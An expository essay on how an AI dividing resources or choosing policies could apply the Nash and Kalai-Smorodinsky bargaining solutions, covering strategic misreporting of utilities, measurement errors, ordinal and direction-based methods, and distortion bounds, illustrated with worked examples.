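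Ana has to know Ben's utility curve, although the AI never learns it. If she took it for a square root when it was linear, she would lead with a bid of 38.2 percent and offer him only 38.2 hours. He would do better to try to dictate, even with a 38.2 percent chance that nobody gets anything. The game also relies on choices under risk, so Ben still loses out for being cautious, as he did in the original calculation.

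Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) point out in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* that such games usually assume that when one person gets their favourite outcome, everyone else is no better off than without an agreement. This is true of dividing hours, but not of the river plans, where Ben's favourite plan was slightly better for Ana than leaving the river alone. Their own game works for any number of people and reaches a relative of the KS solution that first makes the worst-off person's gain as large as possible, then the next worst-off person's, and so on. Everyone must still know everyone else's preferences, which is unrealistic for an AI that serves millions of people.

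Other games for two people lead to different solutions. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, Miyagawa (2002) found four-stage games that lead to the Nash, KS and relative utilitarian solutions. In *Compromise by “multimatum”* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026), two people reach an efficient compromise by taking turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose.

It would be better if each person had a best move that didn't depend on what they knew about the others. *Implementation of the Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution in Dominant Strategies* (Haake 1998) constructs a KS mechanism with this property in a special set-up. But no KS mechanism can have this property for Ana and Ben if the AI knows nothing about their curves. If one existed, the AI could ask for their utilities and make the best moves for them, and neither would have a reason to lie, but the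 table above shows that they do have a reason to lie.

### Lying when honesty pays

The closest experimental evidence on how much people would lie comes from bargaining over a price. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, had 40 students act as buyers or sellers for 50 rounds. Each student alone knew what the item was worth to them. The buyer and seller made sealed offers, and they traded if the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's.

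In an ordinary version of this game, the buyer and seller would trade at the average of their two offers, so the buyer has reason to offer less than the item is worth to them, and the seller has reason to ask for more. Parco and Murphy added a bonus that removed this reason. With the bonus, a buyer who traded earned the item's value to them minus the seller's offer, and a seller who traded earned the buyer's offer minus the item's value to them. Each person's own offer affected whether they traded but not how much they earned from a trade, and Parco and Murphy explained this in the instructions.

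| | Buyers, ordinary game | Buyers, with bonus | Sellers, ordinary game | Sellers, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly honest | 9.7% | 30.9% | 2.5% | 22.2% |
| Shaded by more than a trivial amount | 67.9% | 44.9% | 81.2% | 40.5% |

No seller valued an item above 100, so any offer of at least 100 was safe and some of the buyers' shading was harmless. But the students missed about 11 percent of the worthwhile trades. They shaded less with practice, so some were probably still working out the rules.

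This was a test of haggling, so it doesn't show how people would misreport a utility curve to an AI using the Nash or KS solution. It does suggest that many would lie if they gained from it, and that some would keep lying even if they didn't. In a bargain, this would hurt honest people most. If Ana and Ben both have square-root utilities and only Ana lies, Ben gets 33.3 hours under the Nash solution instead of 50.

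### AI lawyers

Kosoy's proposal to give each user an "AI lawyer" would protect people like Ben. He could tell his lawyer the truth, and the lawyer would report whatever served him best. If all the lawyers were equally capable, nobody would lose out by being honest or bad at strategy. Equal capability would also avoid a gap like the one in Project Deal, where people whose agents ran on a stronger model got better prices.

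However, the lawyers have the same incentive to lie as their clients. Ana's and Ben's lawyers would both report linear utility, and the AI would divide the hours 50/50 even though both lawyers knew the true curves. Kosoy accepts that the result would not be the optimal bargain.

The consequences could be worse in the version of Kosoy's scheme where the disagreement point is everyone's death. A lawyer could falsely claim that its client considers some outcomes worse than death, which would remove those outcomes from the set of possible agreements. Each lawyer would gain from such claims until the risk of ruling out every agreement became too great, so some risk of disaster would remain. If the lawyers knew that the real consequence of disagreement was milder, they would probably lie more, as Ben claims more hours when a breakdown is less bad for him.

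Kosoy also suggests using perfect lie detectors and building in assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies. The detectors might not catch people who deceive themselves, and the assumptions wouldn't rule out Ben's curve, because linear utility is plausible.

### Judging people by their behaviour

The AI could infer Ben's utilities from what he does instead of asking him. He then can't submit a false report, but he can change his behaviour once he knows that the AI is watching. He could take gambles he would normally refuse to look less cautious, or turn down reasonable offers to suggest a better disagreement point. If the AI treats fast choices as a sign of strong preferences, he could choose faster.

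Faking a choice loses a person much utility only if the stakes are high. To look as if his utility were linear, Ben might have to take a coin toss for 100 hours over a guaranteed 49. He would lose 0.2 units of utility, more than the 0.13 he gains by getting 50 hours in the bargain instead of 33.3. With stakes a hundredth as large, he would lose only 0.02 per choice, so he could fake six and still gain overall. Faking would therefore be worthwhile if an AI inferred people's utilities from small everyday choices and used them in a large bargain.

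Kosoy suggests using data from before people had any reason to change their behaviour, but doubts that it would contain enough information. Old records might show how Ben handled small gambles and what he bought, but not how he would compare futures that nobody could have offered him at the time. His preferences may also have changed since then, and if the AI asked him whether they had, he would again have a reason to lie.

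## How measurement errors change the bargained outcome

Errors can also arise when honest people answer incorrectly or an AI misreads their answers. The damage depends more on the kind of error than on its size. Some large errors don't change the bargain at all, but mistakenly crediting Ben with one hour he doesn't have can get him four more hours.

### Errors that cancel

Neither solution changes if the AI records all of Ben's utilities 30 percent too high or adds a constant to all of them, because these are affine changes. But adding the constant only to his utilities from agreements has the same effect as misjudging his disagreement point, which can change either solution.

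The bargained outcome also stays the same if the AI measures each person's gain over disagreement as a fraction of their largest possible gain, but records every fraction raised to the same positive power. The recorded Nash product is then the true product raised to that power, so the same split maximizes both. The KS solution doesn't change either, because equal fractions stay equal when raised to the same power.

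Probability weighting can produce exactly this error. Suppose Ana's utility is linear, Ben's is a square root, and both treat the better side of a coin toss as if it had a 40 percent chance. Ana then values a toss between 0 and 100 hours at 40 hours, and Ben values it at 16. An analyst who fits power curves to these answers gets exponents of 0.76 for Ana and 0.38 for Ben, instead of the true 1 and 0.5. But the ratio between the exponents is right, so both solutions still divide the hours correctly, with 33.3 for Ben under Nash. When the AI knew Ana's true curve and distorted only Ben's, he got 27. So a method that is biased in the same way for everyone can do less harm than one that is accurate for some people and biased for the rest.

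This works only to the extent that people share the bias. In Wakker and Deneffe's money experiment, the certainty-equivalent method made some people's utility curves too curved and others' not curved enough. It also works only when the outcomes involve no risk. If the AI may choose lotteries, a shared distortion can make a lottery look better or worse than a guaranteed split.

### A wrong curve for one person

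Let Ben's utility be his share to the power a, and let Ana's be linear. If x is her share, the Nash product x(1 − x)^a peaks where

1/x = a/(1 − x), so x = 1/(1 + a)

If Ben's true exponent is 1 and the AI measures it as 0.8, Ana gets 55.6 hours instead of 50. Under KS, x = (1 − x)^0.8 gives her 53.9. Ben could cause this error with a modest slip, by saying that a coin toss between 0 and 100 hours is worth 42 hours to him when it is really worth 50.

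The mistake would be hard to detect from the Nash product, which falls only from 0.250 to 0.247 when calculated with the true utilities. But Ben loses 11 percent of his hours to Ana.

KS is less sensitive to the error in this example, but that depends on there being only two people. Suppose everyone values every hour equally, nobody gets anything without an agreement, and the AI again mistakes one person's exponent of 1 for 0.8. The table shows how much of their correct share that person loses.

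| People sharing the hours | Loss under Nash | Loss under KS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 8% |
| 3 | 14% | 16% |
| 10 | 18% | 41% |
| 100 | 20% | 68% |

Under Nash, shares are proportional to exponents, so the loss can't exceed 20 percent. KS compares each person's outcome with having all the hours to themselves. When 100 people share, each should get 1 percent of the hours, which is worth 1 percent of their best outcome. With a measured exponent of 0.8, that share seems to be worth 2.5 percent of the best outcome. The person looks much better off than everyone else, so KS takes hours away until everyone appears to get the same fraction of their best outcome. This is a serious point against KS for an AI that serves many people, at least when the bargain divides a single resource.

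Even with two people, the KS outcome can move further. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that amounts to placing a bus stop on a street one kilometre long. Ana lives at 0 and Ben at 1. Each person loses utility equal to the square of their distance from the stop. If they don't agree, each loses 1, the same as if the stop were at the other end of the street. Both solutions put the stop in the middle.

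Now suppose the AI squares Ana's costs again, so that a stop at x seems to cost her x⁴. She still ranks all the positions in the same order, but walking to the middle appears to cost her 1/16 instead of 1/4. The Nash solution maximises

(1 − x⁴) × (1 − (1 − x)²)

which peaks at about x = 0.60. KS sets the two gains equal, so

x⁴ = (1 − x)², so x² = 1 − x, so x ≈ 0.62

Ana has to walk about 96 metres further under Nash and 118 metres further under KS.

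Gupta and colleagues also simulated ten agents choosing positions on a plane. The agents' costs were lower near the centre, near members of their own group and away from the other group. Both solutions gave reasonable arrangements. When the researchers squared the costs of one group, keeping their signs, both solutions changed completely and favoured that group. In the bus-stop example, by contrast, squaring hurt the person whose costs the AI got wrong. The effect of squaring depends on the scale, because it shrinks numbers below 1 and enlarges numbers above 1.

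This was one arrangement with a drastic distortion, so we can't infer from it how large the errors would usually be. But Gupta and colleagues expect such changes of scale when developers fit numerical utilities to people's comparisons, as they do with reward models.

### A wrong disagreement point

If both utilities are linear, an honest error about Ben's disagreement point has the same effect as a false claim. When the AI overestimates it by 10 hours, Ben gets 55 hours instead of 50 under both solutions.

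When his utility is a square root, he can gain more than the whole error:

| Hours the AI wrongly thinks Ben would get without an agreement | Ben's hours, Nash | Ben's hours, KS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| 10 | 47.9 | 49.3 |

His first hour alone is worth a tenth of his best outcome, so a one-hour error noticeably changes his apparent gain. The AI should therefore measure disagreement points most carefully for the people who are hurt most by getting nothing.

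Small errors in measuring a person's disagreement utility change the bargained outcome in a predictable direction. According to ScienceGate's *disagreement point* listing, Caputo proved that a small rise in a person's disagreement utility never lowers their utility at the Nash solution, even for some non-convex feasible sets.

*Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) shows that random errors need not even out. In its example, a divorcing couple can ask a court to decide who owns a contested vase. The court decides at random, which moves the disagreement point a small distance ε in a random direction.

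In one example, the first player can get at most 1, and the second can get at most 1 minus half of what the first gets. The disagreement point is (0.2, 0.1). The Nash solution is (1, 0.5), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky (KS) solution is about (0.73, 0.63). Moving the disagreement point a distance ε in a random direction lowers the first player's expected payoff by about 0.35ε under Nash, but only by about 0.115ε² under KS. If ε is 0.05, these losses are 0.0175 and 0.0003. The second player gains on average, and so has a reason to keep going back to court.

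The difference arises because the Nash solution in this example already gives the first player the maximum payoff. A move in that player's favour can't raise it further, but a move against them lowers it. If the disagreement point were (0.2, 0.2), the Nash solution would lie on a straight part of the frontier, and small random errors would cancel on average.

The averages also understate how much measurement error can change the payoff in a single case, because rises and falls offset each other. Ignoring direction, the first player's payoff changes by about 0.018 on average under Nash and 0.016 under KS when ε is 0.05. KS's errors go both ways, so they tend to cancel over many cases, but for someone who bargains only once, KS is almost as inaccurate as Nash.

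Kapeller and Steinerberger also derive the only scale-invariant solution for which small random moves bring neither player an expected gain. They don't recommend it, because it is sometimes inefficient, but they argue that a reasonable solution should give both players at least as much as it does. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution seems always to meet this standard, while the Nash solution sometimes gives a player less.

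An AI that knows it is unsure about Ben's disagreement point can compute the bargain from his average disagreement utility, or it can wait until it learns more. Suppose Ben's utility is the square root of his hours, and without an agreement he is equally likely to get nothing or 16 hours. Bargaining at once gives Ana 58 hours. Waiting gives her either 66.7 or 47.3, which averages 57. With linear utilities, waiting would give her the same average as bargaining at once. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) derives a family of solutions from various requirements about this kind of uncertainty. The family includes Nash and the Kalai–Rosenthal solution, a relative of KS.

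### Fear of ruin

The condition for the Nash solution shows which measurements matter most. Moving a tiny amount from Ben to Ana must raise her gain by the same percentage as it lowers his, which means that

(Ana's gain) / (her marginal utility) = (Ben's gain) / (his marginal utility)

Each side of this equation is a person's gain divided by their marginal utility, the slope of their utility curve at the settlement. Kurz and Aumann (1977) called this ratio the *fear of ruin* in *Power and Taxes*, where they analysed how a majority would tax people who keep some protection against having their income seized.

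*Fear of Ruin* (Foncel and Treich, 2005) explains the name. If a person faces a small probability p of losing everything, the most they would give up to remove the risk is about p times this ratio. When ruin means death, the ratio is closely related to the value of a statistical life.

The ratio equals Ana's number of hours, because her utility is linear, and twice Ben's number of hours, because his utility is a square root. If each has 50 hours, Ana would give up half an hour to remove a 1 percent risk of getting nothing, and Ben would give up an hour. Ben is more afraid of a breakdown, so the Nash solution moves hours from him to Ana. This raises her fear of ruin and lowers his until both equal 66.7, where she has 66.7 hours and he has 33.3.

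This condition doesn't depend on the shape of Ben's utility curve above the settlement. If he is likely to end up with about 40 hours, asking him to compare 90 hours with a coin toss between 80 and 100 won't improve the estimate of the Nash solution, though it could help with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It would be better to ask how many of his 40 hours he would give up to avoid a 1 percent risk of no agreement, because his answer directly measures his fear of ruin near the expected settlement, where the AI needs it.

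The AI could ask Ana the same question, adjust the proposed split and ask again. Near an even split, overestimating Ben's fear of ruin by 10 percent would reduce his share by only about 2.4 hours. People tend to overweight small probabilities, so both might give up too many hours to avoid a 1 percent risk, but these errors cancel if both exaggerate by the same factor.

### Which way an error about caution works

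If the AI thinks Ben is more risk-averse than he is, he will usually lose hours. This follows from a theorem Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981, that people bargaining over riskless outcomes do better against a more risk-averse opponent. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, point out that the theorem holds under KS as well as Nash.

The extra bend in the more cautious person's curve makes the slope at any settlement smaller relative to the gain, so their fear of ruin rises and their Nash share falls. The bend also raises the middle of the curve while leaving the ends in place. This makes the person appear closer to their best outcome at every split, so KS gives them less. *Risk properties* (Peters 1992) shows that almost every bargaining solution gives the more cautious person less.

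The theorem doesn't hold for every bargain over risky outcomes. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that risk aversion can help someone who might end up worse off with an agreement than without one. Suppose Ben gets 20 hours without an agreement and Ana gets none. They can instead try a joint project that has a 50% chance of producing 100 hours and otherwise leaves both with nothing, and they bargain over how to divide the 100 hours.

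If Ben's utility is linear, the Nash solution promises him 70 hours if the project succeeds. If his utility is a square-root function, he gets 89.9, because he would refuse anything below 80. An AI that overestimated his caution would therefore give him too much. Many agreements an AI could offer would risk leaving people worse off, so it can't assume that overestimating someone's caution gives them too little, as it usually does. Osborne found that a person's greater caution can also hurt their opponent in a model of strategic bargaining with incomplete information.

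The effect of caution also depends on the theory of choice. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) uses a theory by Menahem Yaari in which utility is linear in money and caution only affects how people weight probabilities. If both people are cautious in this sense, they divide a sum of money equally, however cautious each of them is. If the AI records this kind of caution as a curved utility function, it takes hours from people for no good reason, as it did from Ben.

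Rausser and Simon show that even the original theorem can fail if its condition is relaxed slightly. The theorem requires one person to be more cautious than another about every gamble, including those that could end in disagreement. They prove that for any person, there is someone who is more cautious about all gambles except those that could end in disagreement or something almost as bad, and who still gets more than that person against every opponent.

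To see how this can happen, imagine a desperate Ben who gets 90 percent of his best utility from his first hour, while the other 99 hours add the remaining 10 percent in equal steps. As long as he is sure of one hour, he is neutral to risk. The Ben with square-root utility is more cautious about all those gambles, but he does much better against Ana:

| | Hours, Nash | Hours, KS |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate Ben | 1.0 | 9.2 |
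| Ben with square-root utility | 33.3 | 38.2 |

Desperate Ben badly needs an agreement but hardly cares which one. An analyst who asked him only about gambles between 10 and 100 hours would find that his utility rises in a straight line. If the analyst extended this line down to zero hours, both solutions would give him 50 hours. In the experiments described earlier, the trade-off method started at 6 years of life or 5,000 francs, so it did not measure the utility of smaller amounts. An AI that uses the method needs to ask at least one question that includes disagreement as a possible outcome.

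Loss aversion doesn't always change the Nash solution. People may come to see the settlement as theirs and mind falling short of it. *Risk aversion for losses and the Nash bargaining solution* (Peters, 2021) cites a proof by Jonathan Shalev that this leaves the Nash solution unchanged if each person counts every unit below the settlement at a constant multiple, which can differ between people. Suppose Ana and Ben both have linear utility, but Ben counts every hour below 50 double. The Nash solution stays at 50 hours each, while KS gives Ben only 42.9.

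The result fails if the aversion gets stronger at lower amounts. In an example from Peters, applied to the 100 hours, one person counts each hour below 25 five times as much as each hour above 25. The Nash solution then gives that person 25 hours instead of 50.

### Choosing from a short list of policies

When an AI divides hours, a small error moves the outcome a little. When it has to pick one policy from a short list, the same error may do nothing at all or change the choice completely. Suppose there are two plans for a town, with these gains over disagreement:

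| | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Park | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The Nash product is higher for the market than for the park. If the AI underestimates both gains from the market by 5 percent and overestimates both gains from the park by 5 percent, the products become 0.325 for the market and 0.331 for the park. The AI then picks the park, and Ana loses two thirds of the gain she would have had from the market.

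Measurement errors do less harm when the bargain can be a lottery between the plans. With correct numbers, the Nash solution gives the market a 58 percent chance, and with the errors it gives the market a 49 percent chance. Ana's expected gain drops by only 8 percent, from 0.65 to 0.60. But the town still ends up with one plan or the other, and people may object to letting chance decide.

There is a limit to how much the group as a whole can lose. Suppose the AI knows every person's gain from every option within a fraction e, so each estimate lies between (1 − e) and (1 + e) times the true gain. With n people, the estimated product for the option it chooses is at most (1 + e)ⁿ times the true product. The estimated product for the truly best option is at least (1 − e)ⁿ times the true one. The AI chose the option with the highest estimated product, so

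(1 + e)ⁿ × (true product, chosen option) ≥ (1 − e)ⁿ × (true product, best option)

Taking the nth root of both sides turns the products into geometric means, a kind of average gain:

(geometric mean, chosen option) ≥ (1 − e)/(1 + e) × (geometric mean, best option)

If measurement errors are at most 5 percent, the group keeps at least 90 percent of the best possible geometric mean. The minimum falls to 82 percent for errors of up to 10 percent, and to 67 percent for errors of up to 20 percent. These bounds hold for any number of people and options, and they also cover lotteries. In the town, the mistaken choice lowers the geometric mean from 0.60 to 0.55, a 9 percent loss that is close to the worst case.

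The bound doesn't limit Ana's loss, because Ben's extra gain makes up for it in the geometric mean. KS protects individuals better. Suppose the AI estimates what share of their largest possible gain each person would get from each option, with a relative error of at most e. Suppose also that some efficient option gives everyone equal shares in truth, and that some efficient option does so in the AI's estimates. If KS would give everyone 60 percent of their largest possible gain with correct numbers, it gives everyone at least (1 − e)/(1 + e) times 60 percent with the estimates, because no option can give everyone a larger share than the KS solution does. With errors of up to 5 percent, everyone still gets at least 54 percent of their largest possible gain.

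Both guarantees depend on percentage errors in people's gains, which can be large even when the AI measures utilities fairly well. In the earlier case with 100 people, using an exponent of 0.8 instead of 1 made one person's share look two and a half times as valuable as it was. Percentage errors can also be large for anyone who gains little over disagreement. If Ben's true gain is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the AI misjudges his disagreement utility by 0.02, its estimate of his gain is off by 40 percent. If errors of that size are possible for everyone, the guaranteed fraction falls to 43 percent.

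## Reaching a bargain with less than full utilities

If small errors in people's utilities can do this much damage, an AI might do better to collect less information that it can rely on more. People can rank outcomes, choose between two proposals, or give a rough range far more easily than they can state exact utilities.

### What rankings can and cannot settle

Suppose the AI knows only how Ana and Ben rank the splits of the 100 hours. A bargaining solution that uses only these rankings must give the same hours for any utilities that produce them. In 1969 Lloyd Shapley proved that no reasonable bargaining solution for two people can do this.

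To see why, let Ana's utility be her share x and Ben's be 1 − x. The efficient splits then form a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Now replace Ana's utility with x² and Ben's with 1 − x². Both people still rank the splits as before, and no agreement is still worth 0 to each. The split that was at (x, 1 − x) is now at (x², 1 − x²), which is on the same line. The set of possible utilities is therefore unchanged, so the solution must be the same point, say (0.5, 0.5). But that point gave Ana 50 hours before and gives her 70.7 now. Her hours stay the same only if x = x², which means one person gets everything.

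Safra and Samet's *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players* uses a similar argument to show that only four points stay fixed under every such change: everything for Ana, everything for Ben, the disagreement point, and the ideal point, which is not feasible. Kıbrıs (2012) states that no rule for two people that depends only on rankings can always leave both better off than disagreement.

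The AI could still split the hours equally, but then it would be using the hours themselves and not just the rankings. Shapley's argument also needs a continuous range of outcomes. With a short list of plans, the AI could take the lower of the two ranks each plan receives and pick the plan for which that rank is best. Ben ranked the library first, the pool second and the car park third, and Ana ranked them in the opposite order, so this rule picks the pool. But if the planners added two near-copies of the library, the pool would drop to fourth for Ben, and the library would win.

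Surprisingly, the problem doesn't arise with three people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share 100 hours and get nothing without an agreement. Shapley's method first finds an amount for each person such that, if any one of them got only their disagreement amount, the other two could get exactly theirs, with nothing left over. Here each amount is 50 hours. All three can't have 50 hours, so the method repeats the step with 50 hours in place of the disagreement amounts. If one person had 50, the other two could have 25 each. The next amounts are 37.5 and 31.25, and they converge to 33.3. Each step depends only on which combinations are efficient, so bending someone's utilities doesn't change the result.

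With more than three people, several sets of amounts may satisfy the condition at each step. Safra and Samet found a way to combine these sets, but in *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players*, Samet and Safra (2005) constructed a continuum of efficient solutions that use only rankings and treat everyone alike, so someone would have to choose among them. The AI would also need to know every efficient combination of outcomes, which would be hard when the outcomes are policies for a society.

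Private information gives another reason to consider rules that ignore strength of preference. *Efficiency, durability and ordinality in 2-person bargaining with incomplete information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) considers two people who each know privately how well they would do without an agreement, and who both know that some agreement would be better. If the efficient outcomes form a straight line and the procedure always reaches one of them, the outcome can't depend on these private values. Roughly, if claiming a better fallback brought Ben more hours, he would always claim to have one, because no claim could cause a breakdown.

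### Objections and counter-objections

The Nash solution needs only some of people's rankings of gambles, which contain more information than their rankings of guaranteed outcomes. *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension* (Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra, 1992) restates the solution without utilities. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's textbook chapter *The Nash Solution* presents that definition as an argument between the two people bargaining.

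Suppose the AI proposes a split. Ana can object by demanding one that is better for her, at some risk that the talks collapse. Her objection counts if she prefers this gamble to the proposal. Ben can counter it if he would rather insist on the proposal, at the same risk of collapse, than give in to her demand. The Nash solution is the proposal for which each of them can counter every objection the other makes.

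Suppose Ana and Ben consider splitting 100 hours evenly, and Ana's utility is linear in hours while Ben's is the square root of his hours. Ana demands 60 hours, at a 15 percent risk that bargaining collapses and both get nothing. An 85 percent chance of 60 hours is as good to her as 51 hours for certain, which is more than the 50 she gets from the even split, so she has an objection. If Ben insists on the even split at the same risk, he has an 85 percent chance of 50 hours, which is only as good to him as about 36 hours for certain. He would get 40 by giving in, so he has no counter-objection, and the even split is not the bargained outcome.

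The result is different when Ana gets 66.7 hours and Ben gets 33.3. If Ana demands 70 hours, she will accept at most a 4.8 percent risk of collapse, while Ben will accept up to 5.1 percent to counter her demand.

We can check that this always leads to the Nash solution. Let y be the proposal, x the demand and p the chance that the talks survive, with disagreement worth 0 to both. Ana objects if p·u₁(x) > u₁(y), and Ben can counter if p·u₂(y) ≥ u₂(x). He can counter every objection in which she demands x only if

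u₁(y) / u₁(x) ≥ u₂(x) / u₂(y), so u₁(y)·u₂(y) ≥ u₁(x)·u₂(x)

The proposal that survives every objection is therefore the one with the largest product of gains.

An AI could put these choices to Ana and Ben, move the proposal towards whoever has an unanswered objection, and ask again. Neither has to state a utility. Every gamble includes disagreement as a possible outcome, so the AI would not overlook it if Ben badly needed his first hour. Probability weighting also does less harm here. If Ana and Ben both treat a chance p as if it were w(p), we can replace p with w(p) in both conditions and get the same result.

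The test still disadvantages Ben, who is cautious, because it relies on gambles. *The Time-Preference Nash Solution* describes an alternative that uses questions about delay instead of risk, but this would presumably disadvantage impatient people.

Ben could also bluff by claiming that he would risk a collapse when he wouldn't. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a short game, due to Howard, in which people have to act on such claims:

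1. Ana proposes a split.
2. Ben names another split and a probability p.
3. With probability 1 − p, the talks end without agreement. Otherwise, Ana chooses between Ben's split for certain and a chance p of her own split.

If Ana proposed all 100 hours for herself, Ben's best response would be to name the Nash split and a probability of 66.7 percent. Ana could do no better than accept, but she would first face a one-in-three risk of getting nothing, so she would average only 44 hours. She would do better by proposing the Nash split at the start. As in Moulin's game for the KS solution, each person must know the other's preferences.

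### Asking only which way to move

Gupta and colleagues also don't use gambles. Their mediator asks each person only for their favourite option and, at each step, the direction they would most like to move in from the current proposal. The mediator can work out this direction by suggesting small changes and asking whether each is better, worse or no different, so people don't have to describe it themselves.

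Simply adding up the directions would not work. In the bus-stop example, Ana's and Ben's pulls are equal and opposite wherever the stop is, so it would never leave its starting point. Gupta and colleagues therefore weight each person's direction by their distance from their favourite:

new x = x + α × (sum over everyone of distance to favourite × preferred direction)

Here x is the current proposal, written as a list of coordinates. Each direction is an arrow of length 1, and α sets the step size. If the stop starts 0.3 kilometres from Ana and 0.7 from Ben, the net pull is 0.4 towards Ben. The pull falls to zero in the middle of the street.

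Rescaling Ana's utilities nonlinearly while preserving their order changes how steeply they rise, but not her favourite option or the direction in which they rise fastest, so the result stays the same. No method that uses only directions can always find the Nash or KS solution, because squaring the utility Ana loses by walking moves both solutions but leaves everyone's directions unchanged.

The proofs treat utilities as negative costs and assume that the costs are convex, so each further step away from a person's favourite option is at least as bad for them as the last. The set of options must also be convex, and the efficient options must lie away from its edge. Under these assumptions, the method has at least one resting point, where the weighted pulls cancel. If the costs are strictly convex, every resting point is efficient. To guarantee that the method reaches one, Gupta and colleagues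 also assume that the costs curve upwards at some minimum rate, that their slopes don't change too abruptly, and that the steps shrink at a suitable speed. The method treats everyone alike, and it satisfies Nash's independence axiom if there is only one resting point.

In the simulation of ten agents choosing positions on a plane, squaring one group's costs overturned both the Nash and the KS arrangements. The direction-based arrangement stayed balanced, even though the costs were not convex.

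A second simulation tested how well yes-or-no comparisons can replace exact directions. Ten investors with different time horizons and attitudes to risk shared a fund of between 5 and 50 stocks. The researchers measured error as the final portfolio's distance from the one reached with exact directions, divided by the starting portfolio's distance from it. More comparisons reduced the error, and funds with more stocks needed more comparisons. The median error stayed below 1 even with very few comparisons, which means only that the process usually ended closer than it started. The process could also run for up to 1,000 steps, so even one comparison per step might mean a thousand questions for each person, and real investors would need a program to answer for them.

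A more basic objection is that distance depends on how we describe the options. When the options lie on a line, each person's pull is the gap between the proposal and their favourite, so the method picks the average of the favourites. Suppose Ana wants a speed limit of 20 miles per hour and Ben wants 60. The average is 40. But if we describe the same limits as 3 minutes per mile and 1 minute per mile, the average is 2 minutes per mile, which is 30 miles per hour.

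With several goals, the result can depend on the units. Two pulls cancel only if they are opposite and equally strong, so with two people the method stops at an option equally far from both favourites. If the options differ in cost and in numbers of salmon, counting in millions of dollars instead of dollars may change which option that is. The method avoids Shapley's impossibility by using these distances, so it requires choosing a scale for the options instead of measuring utilities. That may be a good exchange when everyone accepts a natural scale, such as hours or metres, but plans for a whole society don't have one.

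Ben can also still gain by lying about his favourite limit, though exaggerating how strongly he feels has no effect. If he really wanted a limit of 40, he could get exactly that by claiming to want 60.

The update rule also leaves out the disagreement point. If Ben would have 80 of the hours without an agreement, the method would still propose 50 for him, and he would refuse. The AI could instead ask each person for their favourite among the agreements that both would accept. Ana would choose 20 hours for herself, and Ben would choose all 100 for himself. Averaging these gives Ana 10 hours and Ben 90, the same as both bargaining solutions when utilities are linear.

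### Adding a few numbers to a ranking

Computer scientists have studied how much total utility a group can lose when a rule chooses an option using only people's rankings. They measure this loss by the *distortion*, the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to the chosen option's. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) review this work in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*.

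In an example from their review, half of a group prefers plan A and half prefers plan B, and each person's utilities add up to 1. A rule that uses only the rankings may pick A. But A's supporters may be almost indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each plan, while B's supporters get 1 from B and nothing from A. The group's total utility is then about three times as high under B as under A.

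The ratio can be much larger with more options. Suppose n people choose among m options, and the rule picks the option that the most people rank first. At least n/m people rank it first, and each values it at 1/m or more, so its total utility is at least n/m². No option can have a total above n, so the distortion is at most m². No rule that uses only rankings and picks one option for certain can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

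Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, found that asking each person one numerical question helps a great deal. Each person reports how much they value their favourite of the m options. Each option's score is the sum of the answers from people who put it first, and the option with the highest score, W, is chosen. Its total value is at least W. Nobody values any option more than their favourite, so no option's total value can exceed the sum of all the answers, which is at most mW. The distortion is therefore at most m.

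More questions reduce it further. Once the AI knows what Ben's favourite is worth, it can search his ranking for the last option worth at least half as much, then a quarter, and so on. Each search takes about log m questions, because every answer halves the part of the ranking left to search.

| Numerical questions per person | Distortion, up to a constant factor | With 100 options, ignoring the constant |
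|---|---|---|
| None | m² | 10,000 |
| None, but the rule may use a lottery | √m | 10 |
| 1 | m | 100 |
| About log m | √m | 10 |
| About log² m | constant | constant |

If each answer is within a fixed factor of the truth, the distortion rises only by a constant factor, so the answers don't have to be exact. But some problems require many questions. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Few Queries Go a Long Way* that when each person must receive one of n items, a constant distortion requires almost log n questions per person.

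The savings appear only with long lists. With base-2 logarithms, log² m is about 100 for 1,000 options, so the AI might ask a tenth as many questions as it would by asking about every option. For ten options, log² m is about 11, so the AI might as well ask about all ten.

These results concern total utility, so the numbers must be comparable between people. The Nash solution doesn't need comparable numbers, and rankings give stronger guarantees when the aim is a large product of utilities. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) compares the geometric means of people's utilities, which rank outcomes in the same order as the products. It proves that rankings alone are enough to find a lottery, or a division of a budget, whose geometric mean is within a factor of order log m of the best possible. No rule that uses only rankings can guarantee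 a factor of smaller order.

Their rule looks for a lottery x that is roughly *proportionally fair*. This means that, for any alternative y, the average across people of

uᵢ(y) / uᵢ(x)

is at most some small number F. A geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary average, so no alternative can have a geometric mean more than F times that of x. Ebadian and colleagues showed that some lottery achieves an F of order log m for all utilities that fit the rankings.

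With only two options, the factor is √2. Suppose Ben prefers the library and Ana prefers the car park, and the AI tosses a coin. If Ana in fact likes both equally, the library would have given each person their full utility of 1. The toss gives Ben 0.5, so the geometric mean is √0.5, or 0.71, instead of 1.

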